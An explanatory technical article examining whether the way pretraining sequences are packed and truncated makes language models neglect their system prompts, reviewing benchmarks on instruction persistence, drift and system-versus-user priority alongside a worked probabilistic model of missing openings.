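# How pretraining sequence construction affects whether a model keeps following its system prompt

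## How training sequences are built and where the system prompt sits

A large language model generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers who build products on these models usually steer them with a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the conversation and should govern all of it. A system prompt may set a persona, rule out certain subjects or require every answer in French. Models do not always follow it, and they may follow it less reliably as the conversation gets longer.

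One proposed reason that models stop following their system prompts is the way their pretraining sequences are built. Before training, engineers cut documents up and join the pieces into sequences of equal length, mainly to avoid wasting computing time on padding. The cuts often separate text from its opening, so a model trained on a lot of such text might learn that openings matter little, including the system prompt at the start of a conversation. Most of the evidence for this link is indirect.

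### Tokens, prediction and attention

A tokenizer first splits text into tokens, which are common words, word fragments and punctuation marks, each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (Freeburg, 2026) counts 283,267 tokens in *Moby-Dick* without its chapter headings.

Training then consists of next-token prediction. For a sequence of tokens x₁ to xₙ, the model's probability for the whole is a product of one prediction per token:

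P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's parameters to increase this product on real text. The formula has no term for instructions, so if a model trained this way gives weight to the start of a text, it does so because the start helped predict what came later.

A model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens. In causal attention, the usual kind, the model computes a weight at each position for the current token and every earlier one, then mixes in information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. The context window, which is the largest number of tokens the model can process at once, limits how far back attention can reach. The training sequence, which is the fixed-length run of tokens that serves as one training example, is a second limit because attention can't cross its edges. Freeburg says most pretraining still uses a window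 of 8,192 tokens. At that length, *Moby-Dick* becomes 35 fragments, and only one of them contains the book's opening.

### Three documents, two training sequences

Suppose that each word or punctuation mark is one token and that a training sequence holds only eight tokens, the size that *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses in its own illustration. The corpus has three documents: "Snow fell.", "Reply in French. Hello! Bonjour" and "Cats sleep."

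After tokenising, the software adds a boundary token to the end of each document so that the model can tell where one text stops and another starts. The documents then have four, eight and four tokens. Each would fit in its own training sequence, but two of the three sequences would be half empty. Real corpora have the same problem on a larger scale, because most documents are much shorter than the window.

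The common remedy, concatenate-then-split, joins all documents into one stream and cuts it at equal lengths, regardless of where documents begin or end. Ding and colleagues proposed an alternative, best-fit packing, which takes the documents from longest to shortest and puts each into the fullest sequence that still has room for all of it. It cuts only documents longer than the window. The two methods treat the toy corpus as follows.

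| Method | One training sequence | The other training sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Concatenate-then-split | Snow fell . (end) Reply in French . | Hello ! Bonjour (end) Cats sleep . (end) |
| Best-fit packing | Reply in French . Hello ! Bonjour (end) | Snow fell . (end) Cats sleep . (end) |

Both methods fill two sequences exactly, but concatenate-then-split separates the instruction "Reply in French" from the exchange it applies to. The model then has to predict "Bonjour" from "Hello !" alone, when a reply in English would be a better guess. Under best-fit packing, it predicts the same word with the instruction still in context. A cut that leaves part of a document outside the sequence is called a truncation. Head truncation removes the opening, as happened here when "Hello ! Bonjour" lost its instruction.

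Truncation can remove the end of a document instead of the beginning. *Instella* (2025), a report on an open model family, describes a long-context stage that discards any part of the last document that doesn't fit in the sequence. In the toy corpus, that rule would keep "Reply in French ." and discard the greeting and its answer. The model would then never train on a continuation without its beginning, though it would miss the ends of truncated documents.

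Cutting a document can also leave a training example without the special token that many models expect at the start of every input. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) reports that NeMo, a widely used training framework, can split a document across two examples, so that the second starts without this token. Google's Gemma models perform substantially worse when it is missing. The researchers therefore split long documents themselves, at the ends of sentences, paragraphs or sections, so that NeMo would not split them at random points.

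The last step is masking. Plain causal attention ignores document boundaries, so in the first concatenated sequence the model predicts "French" from "Snow fell . (end) Reply in". A document mask blocks attention to other documents in the same sequence, so the model predicts "French" from "Reply in" alone. Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*, write two versions of the product above. The first conditions each token on everything earlier in the sequence, and the second only on earlier tokens of the same document. They argue that unrelated earlier text acts as a distraction during training. However, a mask cannot restore the instruction missing from "Hello ! Bonjour", because the instruction is in another sequence.

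### The stages of training

Sequence construction can change from one stage of a model's training to the next. Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers documented every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text. Mid-training followed, with 100 billion tokens of selected material that included some instruction data. Both stages used concatenate-then-split at 8,192 tokens. A third stage lengthened the context window to 65,536 tokens, and was the only one of the three to use best-fit packing and a document mask. This stage lasted 50 billion tokens for the smaller Olmo 3 model, so about 99% of that model's training tokens before fine-tuning had gone through concatenate-then-split.

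Other recent recipes switch earlier or train for longer on long sequences. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes mid-training on trillions of tokens at a sequence length of 262,144, with best-fit packing chosen partly to avoid "head-side truncation". Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FlashCP*, describe packing with a document mask as widely adopted for large-scale long-context training. Pretraining itself still normally uses short sequences. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, put the typical length at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and add that pretraining text contains almost no records of AI agents at work. They present NVIDIA's recipe, which adds such records at mid-training, where they make up a tenth of the data. Each record keeps the instructions and tool definitions the agent worked under.

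Pretraining produces a base model, which does not reliably follow instructions. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) gives examples of base models writing a plausible continuation of the prompt instead of answering it. One prompt asked for a creative solution to the troubles of Clara, a student with a job and a heavy course load. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B added another question about Clara. The base version of Gemma 3 12B wrote a note on how the solution would be marked, as if the prompt came from an exam paper.

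Supervised fine-tuning turns the base model into an assistant by training it on example conversations. The objective is still next-token prediction, but developers usually compute the loss only on the assistant's tokens. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) keeps system and user text as context but excludes it from the loss. A system prompt therefore affects training only so far as it helps to predict the assistant's replies. The same project packs several conversations into one sequence of 131,072 tokens and preserves the boundaries between them, so a system prompt can appear in the middle of a training sequence even at this stage.

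Reinforcement learning usually comes last. The model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Many developers also train on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the better one relative to the worse.

### The system prompt is the first stretch of tokens

A finished assistant receives its instructions through the same input as the rest of the conversation. Software called a chat template combines the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies into one text, with special tokens to mark who is speaking. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* documentation describes a chat as "still just a sequence of tokens".

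*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open model family from Swiss public institutions, includes a complete sample conversation. Its first token is a marker that opens the system block. Two sentences then tell the model its name and what it can do, and another marker closes the block. Next, a developer block turns on reasoning and declares a weather tool. The user then asks about the weather in Bern. The assistant's part comes last and consists of a line of reasoning, a call to the tool, the tool's output of 18 degrees, and the answer. If a conversation has no system message, the training template still writes an empty system block so that user text cannot take its place.

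The markers are ordinary tokens, and the model had to learn from examples how much authority to give the system block. The fine-tuning data for Apertus 1.5 included about 3.7 million text examples. Roughly 250,000 of them refer to the model's identity, mostly in their system prompts. Only about 30,000 of the 3.7 million (0.8%) have three or more turns, so few text examples require the model to follow an instruction through a long exchange.

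In the toy corpus, "Reply in French ." represents a system prompt and "Hello ! Bonjour" represents the conversation. Unlike in the toy corpus, when someone uses a finished assistant, the instruction is normally still in the context window, however long ago it came. The worry is that a model that often had to predict text without its opening during training will rely too little on the opening when it is present.

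### Four premises

The full hypothesis needs four premises:

1. Standard sequence construction often removes or dilutes the opening on which later text depends.
2. Models trained this way give openings less weight.
3. The tendency survives later training on conversations.
4. It is a material cause of failures to follow system prompts.

The first two draw on an argument by Ding and colleagues that a model forced to predict text that depends on context in another sequence may learn to ignore such context even when it is present. They were concerned with hallucination, meaning output that contradicts the given text or has no support in it. Applying their argument to system prompts is a further inference.

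The premises can fail independently. The first is about data, and anyone with the corpus can check it by counting how often documents are cut. "Dilutes" covers cases like the first concatenated sequence above, where "Snow fell ." sits where a system prompt would and is unrelated to the instruction after it. But a cut does harm only if the later text depends on the document's opening, which is often not the case.

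Even if such cuts are common, the second premise does not follow, because a model could learn to use an opening when one is present and manage without it otherwise. Testing whether it does requires comparing models that differ only in how their training sequences were built.

Premise three depends on how much fine-tuning overwrites. The smaller Apertus model was trained on about 159 billion tokens in its main round of supervised fine-tuning, against some 19 trillion in pretraining across its two versions. Token counts alone are weak evidence of how much is overwritten, because this much smaller stage still turns a model that adds questions about Clara into one that answers them.

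The fourth premise is that the habit causes more than a trivial share of failures. A weak habit could survive every stage of training and still matter little if the model's architecture or the growing conversation causes most of the failures. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it held, the whole argument would have about a 41% chance.

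## What it means for a model to keep following its system prompt

The fourth premise concerns failures to follow system prompts, which take several forms. A model can lose track of an instruction, break one it could still repeat word for word, or drop one because a user asked for something else. Pretraining sequences are a more plausible cause of some of these failures than of others.

### One rule and three ways to break it

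Suppose a developer's system prompt contains the rule "always answer in three bullet points". Recall means that the model can state the rule when asked for its instructions. Compliance means that a particular answer obeys the rule. Persistence means that the model's answers keep obeying the rule as the conversation gets longer. Priority means that the model obeys the rule even when a later message contradicts it, for example when the user writes "just give me a paragraph".

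Suppose that in their first answer, three models all follow the rule to use three bullet points. By turn 30 (a turn is one user message and the reply to it), the forgetful model writes paragraphs and cannot state the rule. The reciting model also writes paragraphs by then, but it states the rule correctly when asked. The yielding model still uses three bullet points at turn 30, but it writes a paragraph for any user who asks for one, even at turn 2.

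| Model | Obeys at turn 1 | Obeys at turn 30 | Can state the rule at turn 30 | Obeys at turn 2 if the user wants a paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetful | yes | no | no | yes |
| Reciting | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Yielding | yes | yes | yes | no |

Checking only the format at turn 30 would give the forgetful and reciting models the same score and miss the yielding model's fault. A model that had learned in pretraining to rely too little on openings would probably look most like the reciting model, because a direct question about its instructions points it back to the system prompt and an ordinary request for a recipe does not. Other causes could produce the same pattern, though.

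When a user asks for a paragraph despite the three-bullet rule, writing one is a priority failure only if the developer meant the rule to hold against the user's wishes. The model can write the paragraph if the developer meant the rule only as a default format, or if the user set the rule.

Persistence is separate from the overall level of compliance. A model that follows its system prompt 60% of the time at both turn 1 and turn 50 is unreliable, but it shows no instruction drift, which is a decline in compliance over the conversation. If a model usually writes three bullet points anyway, an answer with three bullet points is weak evidence that a rule requiring them had any effect.

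### StateTrack-Bench: almost no average decline over 12 turns

Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, built StateTrack-Bench to test recall and compliance separately. Each conversation sets one standing rule and then continues with related requests that never repeat it. One example uses the three-bullet rule, followed by requests such as "explain the pros and cons of each approach", which invite a longer answer. At the test point, the researchers copy the conversation. In one copy the model gets the next request, and in the other it is asked to list its current instructions. Because the copies are separate, the recall question can't remind the model of the rule before it answers the request.

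One study tested seven models at five points between turn 3 and turn 12 and scored 875 answers. To pass, an answer had to keep the rule and do what the user had just asked. The average pass rate, called retention in the study, was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12, a drop of fewer than two answers out of the 175 scored at each point.

Scores varied far more between models than between turns. Overall scores ranged from 62.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for DeepSeek v4 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 64% at turn 3 to 54% at turn 12. No other model's score changed by more than four percentage points, and three improved. Each model gave only 25 answers at each turn, so a single answer accounts for four points.

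For 70 of the 79 failed answers (88.6%), the model stated the rule correctly in the other copy. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounts for 47 of the failures, but the share is still 84.4% without it. In one case, GPT-5.4-mini had to end every answer with an exact word count in brackets. It left the count out of an answer about the weather but stated the rule correctly in the other copy. So most failures looked like the reciting model, though they made up only 8% of all answers.

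The 88.6% figure probably overstates how often models broke a rule they could recite. The 79 failures include every answer that missed the combined standard, and so any answers that kept the rule but failed the task. Zhu and Yuan found such answers in a smaller audit of 70, which scored the two parts separately. DeepSeek v4 Flash kept the rule in all ten of its answers but completed the task in only five.

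The opposite mismatch was more common in that audit. In ten answers the model followed a rule that it had failed to state, while in only three it broke a rule that it had stated. Nine of the ten came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which failed nearly every recall question in the audit. In at least one case Claude refused to state the rule but obeyed it in the other copy. A failed recall test therefore does not prove that the model forgot the rule, because the model may have declined to disclose its instructions.

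The type of rule mattered too. The paper gives two conflicting sets of averages by type, but in both, models did best at remembering facts and worst at logical rules. For instance, GPT-5.4 had a rule never to recommend a product costing more than $50, but eight turns later it recommended headphones at $349.

Compliance fell somewhat when the researchers extended the conversations to 50 turns. In a pilot with 40 scenarios, DeepSeek v4 Flash went from 100% at turn 12 to 95% at turn 50, GPT-5.4 from 96% to 82.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 54% to 32.5%. A second follow-up excluded Gemini and tested the other six models only on numerical, format and logical rules. They followed 94.4% of these rules at turn 12, 95.8% at turn 30 and 90.3% at turn 50.

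At turn 50 of that second follow-up, the models could state every numerical rule but broke five of 24. All five required the model to count something in its own answer. A model that counts badly while writing will break such a rule however much weight it gives its instructions, so at least some failures to follow a rule the model can state are unrelated to how it treats the start of its context.

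### SEQUOR: a clear decline over 50 turns

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) found a much steeper fall. It uses 1,446 constraints collected from real chats, such as "Don't use any pronouns" and "Talk in 3rd person". To exclude constraints that models tend to satisfy without being told, it includes only those violated by at least 70% of answers written without the constraint. This makes the test sensitive to drift, because a model that slips back into its default style will usually fail.

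Their benchmark has 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns each. Eleven models wrote all the replies themselves, and one of them, GPT-oss-120B, judged every reply, including its own. In the simplest condition, where the first user message sets a single constraint for the whole conversation, average accuracy fell by 26.1 percentage points between the first turn and the last.

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model overall, fell by 10.5 points. GLM-4.7-Flash fell by only 4.5 points but was not the most reliable model. In a condition that mixed new and replaced constraints, only Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and the largest Qwen3 model stayed above 70% throughout.

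On answers whose correct verdict the researchers knew, the judge wrongly failed 11.5% of compliant answers and wrongly passed 0.7% of noncompliant ones, so actual compliance was probably higher than reported. If these error rates were the same at every turn, the actual fall in compliance would be about 30 points, slightly larger than the measured fall.

The falls were larger with several constraints. Three constraints at the start led to an average fall of 37.5 points, and adding one every ten turns until there were three led to a fall of 65.4. The second figure is a poor measure of drift because the model has one constraint to satisfy at turn 1 and three at turn 50. In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of extra constraints alone. Across 14 models, the share of tasks passed fell from 33.4% with one constraint to 12.5% with three, while the chance of satisfying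 any individual constraint hardly changed.

### Did the sliding window delete the constraint?

SEQUOR may have a flaw in how it tests early instructions. When a conversation outgrew a model's context window, Canaverde and colleagues used a sliding window, which normally drops the oldest text. The constraint was in the first user message, so it may have been dropped. If so, the model could no longer see the constraint, and its failure to follow it would not be evidence of how models treat early text.

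The researchers report that some models ran out of context but don't say how often. Their token counts allow a rough check. Most of the models had windows of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, and the table lists conversation lengths in the single-constraint condition for six of them.

| Model | Fall from turn 1 to turn 50 (points) | Average tokens per conversation (± spread) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 4.5 | 25,000 ± 19,000 |
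| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 10.5 | 34,000 ± 17,000 |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.0 | 39,000 ± 26,000 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 35.5 | 95,000 ± 50,000 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 40.0 | 31,000 ± 13,000 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.5 | 27,000 ± 12,000 |

Part of GPT-oss-120B's fall may come from deleted constraints, because its longer conversations could have passed 128,000 tokens and the counts leave out its reasoning. But Gemma 3 4B had the largest fall, even though its conversations were far shorter than its window of about 131,000 tokens. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite has a window of more than a million tokens and still lost 10.5 points.

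In another condition, the user replaced the constraint every ten turns, so the one that applied at turn 50 was only nine turns old and almost certainly still in the sliding window. Accuracy at turn 50 was still 22.7 points lower on average than at turn 1, though earlier answers that followed the old constraints may have contributed to this. Accuracy also returned to about its starting level each time a new constraint arrived, so the models could still follow a fresh instruction late in a long conversation. The sliding window may have inflated some results, but it can't explain the general decline.

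### Why the two benchmarks disagree

Conversation length accounts for much of the gap. StateTrack-Bench's main results stop at turn 12. In its extension to turn 50, GPT-5.4 fell 13.5 points, close to the 10.5 that Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite lost in SEQUOR. *ComplexIF* also supports the flat result for short conversations. Xu and colleagues found no trend in compliance between four and ten turns, and models followed constraints from the opening message as often as those stated just before the final answer.

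That last finding is the most direct evidence in these tests that models don't generally neglect the start of a conversation, at least over ten turns. But the earlier replies in each *ComplexIF* conversation came from GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, so a weaker model under test never had its own mistakes in context. In SEQUOR, each model continued from its own earlier replies. The *ComplexIF* length analysis also used only tasks without system prompts, although 529 tasks elsewhere in the benchmark have one.

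The choice of models also matters. SEQUOR's average includes several small open-weight models, and the three Gemma 3 models fell by 34 to 54.5 points. StateTrack-Bench used mostly larger and newer models.

SEQUOR and StateTrack-Bench also start scoring at different points, turn 1 and turn 3, and a model's adherence can fall a lot in between. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) followed two models turn by turn, with 38 runs in each condition. When the prompts put pressure on the constraints, Gemini Flash-Lite broke constraints that it could still state in 42.1% of runs at turn 1, 78.9% at turn 2 and 86.8% at turn 5. GPT-5.4 never went above 21.1%. With neutral prompts, neither model showed a sudden drop. A test that began at turn 3 would have missed most of Gemini Flash-Lite's decline. The jump after one extra turn also doesn't look like a gradual weakening as the instruction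 gets further away.

These results suggest that strong models from early 2026 lose little on a single rule over a dozen turns and often about 5 to 15 points over 50 turns, though Gemini 3.1 Pro does worse. Small open-weight models can lose several times as much. None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

### System prompts over 100 rounds

SEQUOR puts its rules in user messages. StateTrack-Bench does too, according to its main text, although an appendix includes a system prompt template. Neither is a clean test of system prompts, which have their own markers and fine-tuning examples, so models might keep following them more or less reliably than a user's rules.

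Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, did use system prompts. They had seven models play fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, and put the description of the character in the system message. Each conversation ran for more than 100 rounds. Some consisted of interview questions to the character, and others of ordinary requests that real users had made, such as one for a shortbread recipe. (Some earlier studies of fading personas had two models talk to each other, which mixes the effect of length with the effect of the partner.)

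A judge model rated every answer for the character's knowledge, style and staying in character. All three ratings fell over the conversation, and they fell further in conversations where the user made ordinary requests. This difference remained after the researchers controlled for the number of tokens, so length alone does not determine how well a model keeps following its system prompt. Every conversation also fitted within its model's context window, so the character description was always available to the model.

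The researchers also ran the same models without a character for comparison. The drifting models' answers to a personality questionnaire moved away from the character and towards the model's normal answers. By the end, 41% fewer word patterns distinguished the answers given with the character from those given without it. This comparison is a better test of the system prompt's influence than compliance alone, because it measures how much the prompt still changes the output.

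The models became safer in one respect as the assigned character faded. Early on, Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, answered a question about how to hurt someone. After 102 rounds, the character from the system prompt had faded but the safety behaviour from training remained, and the model refused as it ordinarily would.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to a firm rule like "three bullet points", because playing a character is a matter of degree and an ordinary request gives the model little reason to stay in character. The study's conversations of more than 100 rounds are also longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a large collection of real chats. Larger models lost less of their character, but Luz de Araujo and colleagues still found significant losses in the largest ones they tested. Their study remains the best evidence here that instructions in an actual system prompt lose influence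 while they are still in the context window.

### Priority can fail on the first turn

*IHDec* (Liu, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model follows the system prompt or the user when the two conflict, a choice that none of the character conversations required. In one example, the system prompt required two labelled paragraphs in capital letters, but Llama 3.1 8B followed the user's later request for a single paragraph in lower case.

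The evaluation compared cases where the system prompt and user agreed with cases where they conflicted, in single-turn and multi-turn conversations. The scores below are percentages for the models without added defences.

| Model | Agree, single-turn | Agree, multi-turn | Conflict, single-turn | Conflict, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.1 | 65.9 | 15.1 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 71.0 | 75.1 | 31.3 | 23.1 |
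| Qwen3 8B | 84.8 | 85.6 | 27.7 | 25.8 |

Extra turns barely lowered scores when the user's instructions agreed with the system prompt, but when they conflicted, no model scored above a third, even in a single exchange. These models are yielding, meaning that they keep the system prompt's rule into a later turn but drop it when the user objects.

These figures only partly support Liu and colleagues' claim that the problem gets worse over a conversation. From single-turn to multi-turn conflicts, Qwen3 4B lost about eight points and Qwen3 8B about two, while Llama gained 16. The multi-turn cases also appear to have only two user turns, so they provide little evidence about whether a model keeps following its system prompt over a long conversation.

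Larger models were no better at priority in these tests. In a separate comparison on the same benchmark, Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters all scored between 12.1% and 12.9%. In the persona experiments, however, larger models kept their characters better, which is another reason to treat persistence and priority as different abilities.

*Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (Yeo, 2026) tested 16 models that handle both images and text. When the user contradicted the system message, compliance with the system message fell sharply in the open-weight models but stayed stable in the best proprietary ones. Differences in fine-tuning are a likely reason, but this comparison can't establish that.

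The *IHDec* experiments also included a check on whether the system prompt loses because it comes first. The researchers calculated the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer, once with the full input (P) and once with one party's text removed (Q). They defined that party's influence as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two:

influence = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

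The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The influence is zero if removing the text makes no difference, and it can't exceed log 2.

When the system prompt and the user's text conflicted, the user's text often had more influence. Liu and colleagues then moved the system prompt to the end of the input, right before the answer, but the user's text still had more influence when the model broke the system prompt's rule. If these failures happened mainly because the model had learned to neglect openings, the move should have helped the system prompt outweigh the user's text. The check covers only one unmodified model and the first token of each answer, and Liu and colleagues treat their influence score as a diagnostic sign, not as proof of cause. Even so, the result makes truncated training text a poor explanation for priority failures.

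## Truncation and text that has lost its opening

Truncation could still help explain why models drop a rule that nobody has challenged, but only if the first two premises hold: cuts often remove openings that later text needs, and models trained on such text give openings less weight. Ding and colleagues provide most of the evidence on both. They counted the cuts, worked out the effect of a missing opening in a simplified process, and trained models on text with many cuts and on text with few.

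### Cutting documents that would have fitted

Their illustration uses five documents of 14, 7, 5, 2 and 3 tokens, here called A to E, and training sequences of eight tokens. Concatenate-then-split joins the documents into a stream of 31 tokens and cuts it after the 8th, 16th and 24th tokens. Best-fit packing arranges the same tokens differently.

| Training sequence | Concatenate-then-split | Best-fit packing |
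|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (tokens 1–8) | A (tokens 1–8) |
| 2 | A (9–14), B (1–2) | B (whole), one space empty |
| 3 | B (3–7), C (1–3) | A (9–14), D (whole) |
| 4 | C (4–5), D (whole), E (whole), one space empty | C (whole), E (whole) |

Only document A is too long for one sequence, but concatenation also cuts B and C. This puts 13 of the 31 tokens in a sequence that lacks the opening of their document: six from A, five from B and two from C. With best-fit packing, only the six tokens from A are in such a sequence.

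The algorithm is called best-fit-decreasing. On this example it takes the following steps:

1. Split A into pieces of eight and six tokens, because it exceeds the limit. Sort all the pieces by length: 8, 7, 6, 5, 3, 2.
2. Put the piece of eight in the first sequence, which is now full.
3. Start a second sequence for the piece of seven, which leaves one space.
4. Start a third for the piece of six, which leaves two spaces.
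5. Start a fourth for the piece of five, which leaves three.
6. Put the piece of three in the fourth sequence, the only one with enough room.
7. Put the piece of two in the third sequence, again the only one with enough room.

Given a choice between a gap of two and a gap of three, the piece of two would go in the gap of two.

Finding the smallest number of sequences is a version of the bin packing problem, which has no known fast exact solution. Best-fit-decreasing can in theory need up to about 22% more sequences than the minimum, but real corpora contain so many short documents that almost every gap gets filled. On RefinedWeb, a web corpus of roughly a billion documents, concatenation produced about 260 million sequences of 2,048 tokens, and best-fit-decreasing produced only 6,253 more. Ding and colleagues sped up the search by tracking the available gap sizes, of which there are at most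 2,048, instead of every sequence. Packing a billion documents then took three hours on a single processor thread.

With 260 million sequences and a billion documents, concatenation makes roughly one cut for every four documents. At 8,192 tokens per sequence, the number of sequences falls to 65 million, or roughly one cut for every 15 documents.

Longer documents are more likely to be cut. If a document is equally likely to start at any position in a sequence and is no longer than the sequence, its chance of being cut is its length minus one, divided by the sequence length. A 500-token page has a 24% chance of being cut with 2,048-token sequences and a 6% chance with 8,192-token sequences. For a 2,000-token page, the chances are 98% and 24%.

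Best-fit packing does little for documents far longer than the window, such as *Moby-Dick*. One remedy is to let neighbouring pieces overlap, which the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* lists as an option alongside plain splitting and dropping such documents. Yin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested overlap on a small scale in *Improving Continual Pre-training Through Seamless Data Packing*. They added a description of an invented conference to a set of news articles, cut the text into sequences of only 32 tokens and asked the trained models when and where the conference would take place. The model trained with best-fit packing gave the right date in none of five attempts and the right place in two. The model trained on overlapping pieces gave the right date in three and the right place in all five. Five attempts are very few, and the test measures whether a model learned a fact in training,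 not whether it uses an opening that is in its context.

### One vote among three

Ding and colleagues use a sequence of bits to show how missing openings could affect learning. The first bit, X₀, is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each later bit copies X₀ with probability p and takes the opposite value with probability q = 1 − p. The later bits don't influence one another, so anyone who knows X₀ can ignore the bits in between when predicting the next one.

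Ding and colleagues compare two models, one trained on whole sequences and one trained on sequences missing X₀. They assume that both have enough data to learn the exact probabilities, and then give both whole sequences to continue.

Suppose that p is 0.8 and the bits so far are 1, 0, 0. The model trained on whole sequences has learned that only the first bit matters, so it predicts that the next bit is 1 with probability 0.8.

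The model trained without X₀ has only ever seen copies of a bit that was out of view. It therefore treats all three visible bits as copies and uses them to infer the hidden one. By Bayes' rule:

P(hidden bit is 1) = pq² / (pq² + p²q) = 0.032 / (0.032 + 0.128) = 0.2

The next bit is a 1 if the hidden bit is 1 and gets copied, or if the hidden bit is 0 and does not get copied:

P(next bit is 1) = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32

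This model doesn't ignore the first bit. It counts it as one vote among three, and the two zeros outvote it.

A history like this is uncommon, because both copies differ from X₀ only 4% of the time. Usually the later bits agree with the first, and both models make nearly the same prediction. When p is 0.8, the model trained without X₀ has a loss (the prediction error that training minimises) about 6% higher after three bits and less than 1% higher after eleven, averaged over all histories. The gap always shrinks towards zero as the sequence grows, but more slowly when p is closer to 0.5, because each copy then carries less information about the original.

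X₀ resembles a system prompt in that it comes first and everything after it is supposed to depend on it. The later bits correspond to the model's answers, most of which follow the rule, and the history 1, 0, 0 corresponds to a conversation in which the model has already broken the rule twice. A model trained on whole sequences would return to the rule, while a model trained without openings would tend to continue its recent lapses. If all the answers so far had followed the rule, the two models would behave alike. On this analogy, truncation is most harmful after something else has caused a lapse, and distance from the instruction is not harmful in itself.

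Ding and colleagues don't make this comparison. They also consider only models trained entirely with or entirely without X₀, whereas real training data mixes whole and truncated documents. The mixed case below is therefore also an illustration, not one of their results.

Suppose that 30% of training sequences have lost X₀ and nothing marks which ones. A model that sees 1, 0, 0 first has to judge whether the leading 1 is really X₀. The history has a probability of ½q² = 0.02 among whole sequences and ½(pq² + p²q) = 0.08 among truncated ones, so:

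P(sequence is whole) = (0.7 × 0.02) / (0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.08) ≈ 0.37

P(next bit is 1) ≈ 0.37 × 0.8 + 0.63 × 0.32 ≈ 0.50

Only 30% of the training sequences were truncated, but the model assigns a 63% probability to this one being truncated, because two bits that differ from the first are much more common when the first bit isn't X₀. The table gives the probability that the next bit is 1 for other histories.

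| Bits so far | Trained on whole sequences | 30% of sequences truncated | All sequences truncated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 1, 0 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

The size of the effect depends on how common truncation is. With 5% of sequences truncated, the prediction after 1, 0, 0 is 0.72, a little below the 0.80 of a model trained on whole sequences.

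It also depends on the model being unable to distinguish whole sequences from truncated ones. If every whole sequence started with a special token and no truncated one did, the best prediction after that token and 1, 0, 0 would be 0.8, no matter how many truncated sequences the model had trained on.

### Whether the model can tell that it has the opening

Real training data contains special tokens at boundaries, but developers place them differently, and some placements don't indicate whether a text's opening is present.

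*Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* reports that when NeMo splits a document, the second part lacks the beginning-of-sequence token. A model trained on such sequences could learn that text without this token has probably lost its opening.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *What Makes Position Zero Special?* that Llama and Mistral models start every sequence with a beginning-of-sequence token, while Qwen and Pythia models don't use one. If a sequence that begins partway through a document also gets this token, the token marks the start of the training example, not the start of the document. A model trained this way would have to infer from the text itself whether a sequence began with a document's opening.

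End-of-document tokens can also help a model tell a complete document from the continuation of a cut one. In plain concatenation, a document that starts partway through a sequence follows the previous document's end token, while the continuation of a cut document starts a sequence and has no end token before it. A document mask can remove this difference. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes sequences of about 16,000 tokens with a document mask and an end token only where a document truly ends. The mask presumably hides the previous document's end token, which would leave no special token to distinguish a complete document from a continuation.

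Models come to depend on where the beginning-of-sequence token appeared in training. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports experiments on models trained with this token always in first position. Removing it at inference made the models perform worse and lose their attention sink, a token (usually the first) that receives a lot of attention whatever its content.

In Ding and colleagues' process, once X₀ is missing, predicting the next bit is the same as predicting the flips of one of two biased coins without knowing which one. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) describes small transformers trained on sequences from similar hidden coins. How close the models came to the theoretical best predictions "depended critically" on a beginning-of-sequence token. So even in a very simple setting, a transformer doesn't necessarily learn the exact probabilities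 that Ding and colleagues assume.

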